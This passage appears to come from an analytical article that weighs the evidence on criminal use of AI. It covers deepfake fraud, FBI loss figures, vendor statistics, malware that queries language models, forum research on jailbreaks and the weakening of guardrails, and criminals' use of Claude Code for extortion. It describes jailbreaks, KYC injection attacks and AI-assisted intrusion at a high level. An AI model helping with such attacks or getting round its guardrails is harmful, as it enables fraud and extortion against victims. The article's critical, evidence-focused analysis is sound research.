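Most of the other crimes in the July 2025 report are older than deepfakes. In executive impersonation, a scammer posing as a boss persuades a junior employee to transfer money or reveal data. The researchers mention the 2019 energy firm case but describe a WhatsApp audio message, whereas the 2020 report describes a phone call. In virtual kidnapping, the caller claims to hold captive a relative who is actually safe, and plays a clip of the relative's cloned voice. Romance scammers build trust over weeks or months, and can now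 appear on video as the attractive person in their photos.

Police have confirmed some of this. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people who specialised in deepfake romance scams. In 2025, Spanish police arrested six over an investment scam advertised with fake videos of national celebrities. These arrests are better evidence that criminals use deepfakes than a seller's portfolio is, though they are weak evidence of how common the crimes are.

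False job candidates are a more recent problem. According to TrendAI, the applicant uses a real person's identity and CV, appears in the interview with a live face swap and gets answers to technical questions from a chatbot. Once hired, the impostor may draw a salary for months before stealing data or installing ransomware. In their fourth report, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe North Korean state operatives who kept such jobs for months or years and whose pay went to the regime. They mention AI-enhanced profile photos but no live face swaps. The operatives otherwise relied on false work histories, stolen credentials and tools that hid their location.

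Deepfakes have changed sexual extortion more than the other crimes. Blackmailers once had to persuade victims to send intimate pictures, but "nudifying" apps can now make them from ordinary photos. The July 2025 report lists subscriptions from $2.99 to $22 a month, and some apps are free. In the fourth report, Ciancaglini and Sancho warned that this exposes people who were less often targeted before, especially teenagers and older people. Generated images of child abuse also make it harder for police to find real children who need rescue. One of the more accurate predictions in the 2020 report was that criminals would use fake nude images for extortion.

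Ciancaglini and Sancho were less sure about video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which create a scene from a written description and need no footage of the target. They listed computing costs, usage restrictions and watermarks as obstacles, and called the prospect of a new wave of video fraud "uncertain". But a few lines later they wrote that video deepfakes would become a major threat and that it was "simply a matter of when". They cited no criminal case that used such a generator. For 2026 they forecast better and cheaper deepfakes, but no sudden explosion of AI crime.

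The July 2025 report also recommends that companies making these tools verify users' identities, ask why a user wants another person's likeness, filter requests, mark the output as AI-generated and keep logs. Some companies already add watermarks, but paying customers can often remove them. These measures would do little about free programs that criminals run on their own machines. The report ends by promoting Trend Micro's own deepfake detector, while acknowledging that the detector is "not foolproof".

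### Losses and estimates

Trend Micro's *AI-Generated Media Drives Real-World Fraud, Identity Theft, and Business Compromise* (2025), the press release for the July report, said the report would expose the "scale" of deepfake crime and described a surge in attempts to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The report gives no count of these attempts. Its main figure on frequency comes from Trend Micro's internal data, which show that the share of attempted video scams using deepfakes rose from 4% in February 2025 to 24% in March. The report doesn't give the number of scams behind those percentages, so the increase could be mostly noise.

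The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It includes a total for AI-related crime, which the bureau had not recorded for 2023 or 2024. Victims filed 22,364 AI-related complaints, about 2% of all complaints, and reported losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Losses from all complaints | AI-related share of losses |
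| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $122 million | 2.4% |
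| Identity theft | 460 | $1.6 million | $186 million | 0.9% |

The $893 million includes scams in which AI only wrote the messages, so it does not measure deepfake fraud alone. Investment fraudsters, for example, use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once. The figure also depends on what victims noticed. Some will have missed a deepfake, and others may have wrongly blamed AI. The FBI argues that the much larger total for investment fraud shows that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap could equally consist of scams that did not use AI.

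Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate executives or business partners to redirect payments, is the category closest to the executive frauds in Ciancaglini's reports. The 135 AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all complaints of this type. The Hong Kong company lost almost as much as all 135 complainants together. These frauds seem to be rare and expensive, although victims may investigate large losses more carefully and so be more likely to discover that AI was used.

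Losses from virtual kidnapping look small by comparison. The FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a loved one in trouble, at just over $5 million, without saying how many callers used a cloned voice. Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm from sexual extortion. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025, including 11,316 from people under 20, but does not say how many involved fabricated images. Losses also understate the harm from false job candidates, who often want access to a company's network more than a salary.

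These statistics barely measure KYC fraud, even though Sancho and colleagues consider it the main criminal use of deepfakes. The FBI has no category for it. People may never find out that a criminal used their identity card, and a bank may lose nothing by opening an account for a money launderer.

Most of the available numbers come from companies that sell identity checks. Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks* reports that deepfakes made up one in five biometric fraud attempts recorded by the vendor Entrust, and that deepfaked selfies rose by 58% in 2025. The data come from Entrust's own identity checks between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its *Deepfakes, Social Engineering and Injection Attacks on the Rise*. The figures are at least based on real applications, but a vendor can only count the fakes it catches, so better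 detection would look like more fraud.

iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) is harder to interpret. In an injection attack, the criminal feeds false images into the checking system in place of what the camera sees. iProov, another vendor, reported that such attacks on Apple's mobile devices rose by 741% in a year, but its announcement gives the growth without a starting number. An increase from 10 attacks to 84 would produce about the same percentage. Group-IB, a security company that spent months monitoring closed forums and scammers' chats, described live deepfakes more modestly as an emerging niche.

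Biometric Update's *EU cybersecurity agency outlines good practices for remote identity proofing* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found that deepfakes were considered the hardest biometric attacks to counter, whether a criminal shows them to the camera or injects them. One possible defence is to read the electronic chip in the applicant's passport or identity card, but ENISA found that EU countries have inconsistent rules on this and that private companies may not always be allowed to do it. Chip reading would stop a criminal who has only a picture of a stolen card, but someone with the card itself would still need a matching face, which deepfake sellers offer.

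## Why criminals adopt AI slowly, and how the claim has held up

In a May 2024 article for TrendAI, Ciancaglini and Sancho explained the slow uptake of AI with three rules about criminals who are motivated by money. These criminals try to earn a given sum with as little effort and risk of prison as possible. They adopt a new tool only if it brings a higher return than the tools that already work for them. And they change one part of an operation at a time, because anything unfamiliar might go wrong.

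In MIT Technology Review's *Five ways criminals are using AI*, published the same month, Ciancaglini said most criminals are "not living in some dark lair and plotting things". He described them as "regular folks" who have routine work to do and want to be productive like anyone else.

The rules are better at explaining which uses of AI spread than why adoption is slow. Asking ChatGPT to translate a phishing email costs almost nothing and fits into an existing scam, so the rules predict that criminals would adopt it quickly. They did, and the May 2024 article describes translation as one of the most disruptive features for criminals because it let them target people who speak other languages. By contrast, WormGPT had no real successor, because a jailbreak was cheaper than training a new model.

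The rules are also hard to prove wrong, because criminals' decision to adopt or ignore a tool can itself be taken as evidence of whether it was better than the old one. The rules can be tested only if someone estimates the costs and returns in advance. The rules also describe criminals who already have a working method. Newcomers have no such method to protect, and one inventive seller can take on the risks of a new tool for many customers.

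Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol made an earlier version of this argument in their 2020 report, which suggested three reasons why criminals had made so little use of deepfakes since 2017. People usually expose fake content quickly, so its effect is brief. A convincing video took a lot of skill, and criminals would struggle to find a data scientist to make one. Existing methods were also cheaper, easier and probably more effective.

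The 2020 list's points about skill and existing methods are close to the 2024 rules. Its point about exposure applies more to political disinformation than to fraud, because a fake voice on the phone only has to convince the victim until the money is gone. The list does not include the risk of arrest, which became central in 2024.

The 2020 authors warned that their reasons might not last, because better tools would reduce the skill needed. This happened, and by July 2025 Ciancaglini's team thought deepfakes were well worth the cost, which supports the economic argument that adoption depends on cost. But the introduction to the 2020 report says that criminals had been "swiftly integrating new technologies", so the authors had not yet settled on slow adoption as a general rule.

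### How the assessment changed

In an August 2023 TrendAI article, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that AI was not disrupting the criminal underground the way it was disrupting industry. They said advances in the underground were "moving at the same pace as in every other industry".

By May 2024 they thought criminals lagged behind industry. They also wrote that little had changed, and said they had called the pace of adoption "rather conservative" the year before, which isn't quite what they had written. Both assessments could be right if legitimate companies had sped up in the meantime, but the researchers did not argue this. They cited a figure of up to 92% for the share of software developers using language models but had no equivalent figure for criminals, so the lag was their impression from watching the market.

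Two months later, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that criminal abuse of generative AI was developing "at a blazing pace", but in the same article they described demand for criminal chatbots as "growing slowly but steadily". These statements are compatible if the first is about the supply of tools and the second about their use. Most of the new products were deepfake programs that the researchers knew from advertisements and demo videos, and the number of products on sale is not evidence that many criminals use them.

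The fourth report came out on 28 January 2026, according to Trend Micro's research index page, *Cybercriminal Underground*. In it, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that criminal AI had moved "from experimentation to industrialization", but they called the outlook for 2026 "incremental". These descriptions are also consistent, because by industrialisation they meant that a few dependable sellers had displaced many short-lived ones, and a market like that can improve gradually. Their statement that "the barrier to entry has collapsed" is harder to reconcile with the rest of the report, where they doubt that everyday criminals have the skill to use AI as spies do.

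The bigger conflict is with Trend Micro's other forecasts. On 25 November 2025, Trend Micro (2025) announced that AI was already enabling attackers to run entire campaigns autonomously, from reconnaissance to extortion. In the press release, Ryan Flores, the head of Ciancaglini's team, predicted that people would remember 2026 as the year cybercrime "stopped being a service". ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'* covered a similar prediction that AI agents would massively increase the volume of attacks. Nine weeks after the press release, Sancho said there would be no "sudden explosion of AI-driven chaos", as Tarre (2026) reported in *AI crime matures as jailbreak, malware & deepfakes grow*. It is hard to see how both forecasts for 2026 could be right.

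Trend Micro sells defences, so the claim that criminals adopt AI slowly runs against its commercial interest. This makes the claim somewhat more credible than the dramatic language around it.

Other writers have also overstated the findings. In *AI crime*, an article for UNICRI, Maras (2026) cites the August 2023 article to support the claim that AI-enhanced malware quickly identifies vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. The 2023 article describes a much more ordinary use of AI, in which programmers ask ChatGPT for pieces of code.

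### Malware that queries a model

Malware that requests code from a language model while it is running is a good test of the rules, because its costs are fairly easy to see. The 2020 searches for malware that used AI found nothing. By the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho could list five programs of this kind:

| Program | Who reported it | What it asks a model for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MalTerminal | SentinelLabs, September 2025 | Ransomware, or code that gives the attacker remote control |
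| LameHug | Ukraine's computer emergency response team, July 2025 | Code that finds information on the machine and sends it out |
| PromptLock | ESET, August 2025 | Ransomware that differs with every infection |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google, November 2025 | Ways to disguise its own code |
| QUIETVAULT | Google, November 2025 | Code that finds more data to steal |

Few of these are clear examples of ordinary crime. PromptLock turned out to be a demonstration by researchers at New York University. PROMPTFLUX looked unfinished, with some features still switched off. Ciancaglini and Sancho identify targets only for LameHug, which was aimed at Ukrainian state agencies. The Ukrainian team attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that may work closely with the Russian army.

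The two researchers doubted that many criminals would adopt the technique. Malware that contacts a commercial model needs an API key, and once the provider notices the abuse it can revoke the key and disable every copy at once. Supplying new keys would only make the provider look harder at the requests. Malware that runs its own model avoids the provider but has to download 10 gigabytes or more to each victim's machine, which someone is likely to notice.

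The results also vary. If an attacker has 100 infected machines request code for the same new feature from a chatbot, some will receive code that works differently and some will receive code that does not run. Conventional malware does the same thing on every machine, and the attacker can test it first.

The second rule applies convincingly here, because a better, tested alternative exists. The limits are not permanent, though. Better models make fewer mistakes, and revoking a key works only after the provider has spotted the problem. The argument also covers just one way of using AI in malware. A criminal can ask a model for code in advance, test it and release an ordinary program. This avoids all three problems and leaves little for an investigator to find, so even if malware that queries models failed, we would learn little from that about how much malware is written with AI's help.

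Ciancaglini and Sancho thought the technique might suit small, targeted attacks. They distinguish state-backed spies, who have specific targets and the money and patience to accept costs that would ruin a business, from ordinary criminals, who have limited resources and look for whatever victims they can find.

In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers with suspected links to China had used its Claude models for reconnaissance, targeted phishing and malicious scripts against government bodies and critical infrastructure. Ciancaglini and Sancho thought the campaign showed that sophisticated attackers wanted unrestricted AI, but not that everyday criminals wanted it or could use it.

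### What forum users do with AI

The best independent evidence about everyday criminals comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study from three British universities. It uses CrimeBB, a Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The title refers to two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", AI does so much of a gang's work that one person can run the whole operation. In "vibercrime", chatbots help with coding and bring in some beginners, but the business of crime stays much the same.

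They searched the database for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. The words included "model" and "prompt", so the total is not a count of conversations about AI.

Two of the researchers then analysed 3,203 threads by hand. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a statistical model had found. A language model running on their own computers selected the other 2,603 as being about vibe coding (getting AI to write software from plain-language requests) or about using it for hacking. About a fifth of its choices were irrelevant, and the researchers ignored its finer labels because they were almost always wrong. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

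Most of the sample therefore came from threads that a model had picked for being about AI coding. This method should have found any forum users who were boasting about their success with it, but Hughes and colleagues found very little such boasting. Skilled programmers said that chatbots saved time on routine tasks, often in their day jobs or hobbies. Beginners got little out of them and did better with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a language model built in.

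AI was more useful in businesses that already depended on volume. Forum users generated blogs for advertising revenue, ran social media bots, wrote cheap e-books and produced material for romance scams. Avoiding detection still took a lot of human work, and profits often fell as more people tried the same thing. Some romance scammers complained of losing potential victims to legitimate chatbots.

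The findings contradict Sancho and Ciancaglini's statement in August 2023 that "anyone with a broken moral compass" could now create malware without knowing how to code. Forum users said a beginner does not know what to ask for, or which part to fix when the program fails. The three rules also suggest that being able to generate malware changed little for beginners, because they could already buy or copy tools that worked better.

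Hughes and colleagues also found what they called "compelling evidence" that guardrails work. Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Early jailbreaks had been easy to find, but from late 2024 users complained that new ones were scarce and usually lasted a week or less. Ciancaglini had told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that a jailbreak worked for "a couple of weeks". Neither figure was measured, but together they suggest that jailbreaks were becoming harder to maintain.

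Some users switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer cannot update a downloaded copy, but they complained that these models were slower and less capable. That complaint dates from 2025 at the latest, and open-weight models have improved a lot since, so this part of the case for guardrails is probably weaker now.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that the study has passed peer review. It describes the change as evolution rather than revolution, which is almost exactly the third rule. The researchers advised industry "don't panic yet". They thought the more immediate danger was that companies would adopt poorly secured AI agents, which criminals could then attack with little skill.

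Open forums give only a partial view, however, because Hughes and colleagues could not see invitation-only groups or private conversations, and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. The researchers replied that real success would have produced a visible trade in tools, guides and services. But when forum users asked for certain kinds of automation, others told them to use the agents that legitimate companies already offered. If the best tool is an ordinary commercial product, criminals have less to sell one another, so the lack of a visible trade is weaker evidence that they aren't using AI successfully.

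### Attacks with commercial AI agents

AI companies can see some criminal use that doesn't appear on forums. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations. This case is a problem for Ciancaglini and Sancho's distinction because the attacker wanted money, not secrets. Their fourth report, published five months later, discusses the espionage case Anthropic reported but not this one. The extortion case is also much closer to the stand-alone complex than anything Hughes and colleagues found on the forums.

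The campaign is a serious counterexample to the idea that only spies have the skill and motive to use AI agents, though one case does not show how common such attacks are. It fits the economic rules fairly well, since stealing data and demanding money is an old crime and the agent reduced the work involved.

Cisco Talos has since collected evidence from attackers' own computers. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed logs of requests that attackers typed into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and similar products. These logs are better evidence of use than forum posts because they record what attackers did rather than what they told other people. They come from machines Talos could observe, so they can't establish what share of criminals work this way.

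Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that forums have carried more offers since January 2026 to hire or work with people who can put AI to use, including advertisements for prompt engineers. Sellers traded API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. One advertised an update connecting Claude to Cobalt Strike, an established tool for controlling machines after a break-in. Sophos thought such additions mostly brought convenience and marketing value rather than new techniques, though its researchers had not tested the products. They found that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their toolkits for deceiving people. Some forum users doubted its value, and others worried that it would take their work.

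### The forecast for May 2026

Ciancaglini and Sancho ended their May 2024 article for TrendAI by predicting that generative AI could enable "truly disruptive attacks", but that these would probably not become widespread for another 12 to 24 months. A reader quoted the article on 9 May 2024 in a comment on Schneier's *How Criminals Are Using Generative AI* (2024), so the 24 months ended in early May 2026 at the latest.

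The forecast did well as a warning against expecting too much too soon. Hughes and colleagues found no evidence of major structural disruption up to the end of 2025, and only about 2% of complaints to the FBI that year involved AI. The extortion campaign against 17 organisations, which came to light 15 months after the article, showed that a disruptive attack was possible within the period, but not that such attacks were widespread.

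The forecast also seems to imply that disruptive attacks would become common by about May 2026, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported a surge of AI crime tools on the dark web that June, based on an account by Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. In August, Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026), a Japanese analysis of threats in the first half of the year, said that autonomous AI had already made "machine-speed" attacks a reality and that defenders needed machine-speed protection. Both companies sell security products, and a growing market and the existence of such attacks don't show how many criminals carry them out.

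Ciancaglini and Sancho did not define "disruptive" or "widespread", which makes the forecast hard to score. If fluent phishing in any language counts as disruptive, they were too cautious, because they had already found criminals using AI for it when they wrote the article. If they meant break-ins that an AI agent largely carries out by itself, these had happened by May 2026, but nobody had shown they were common.
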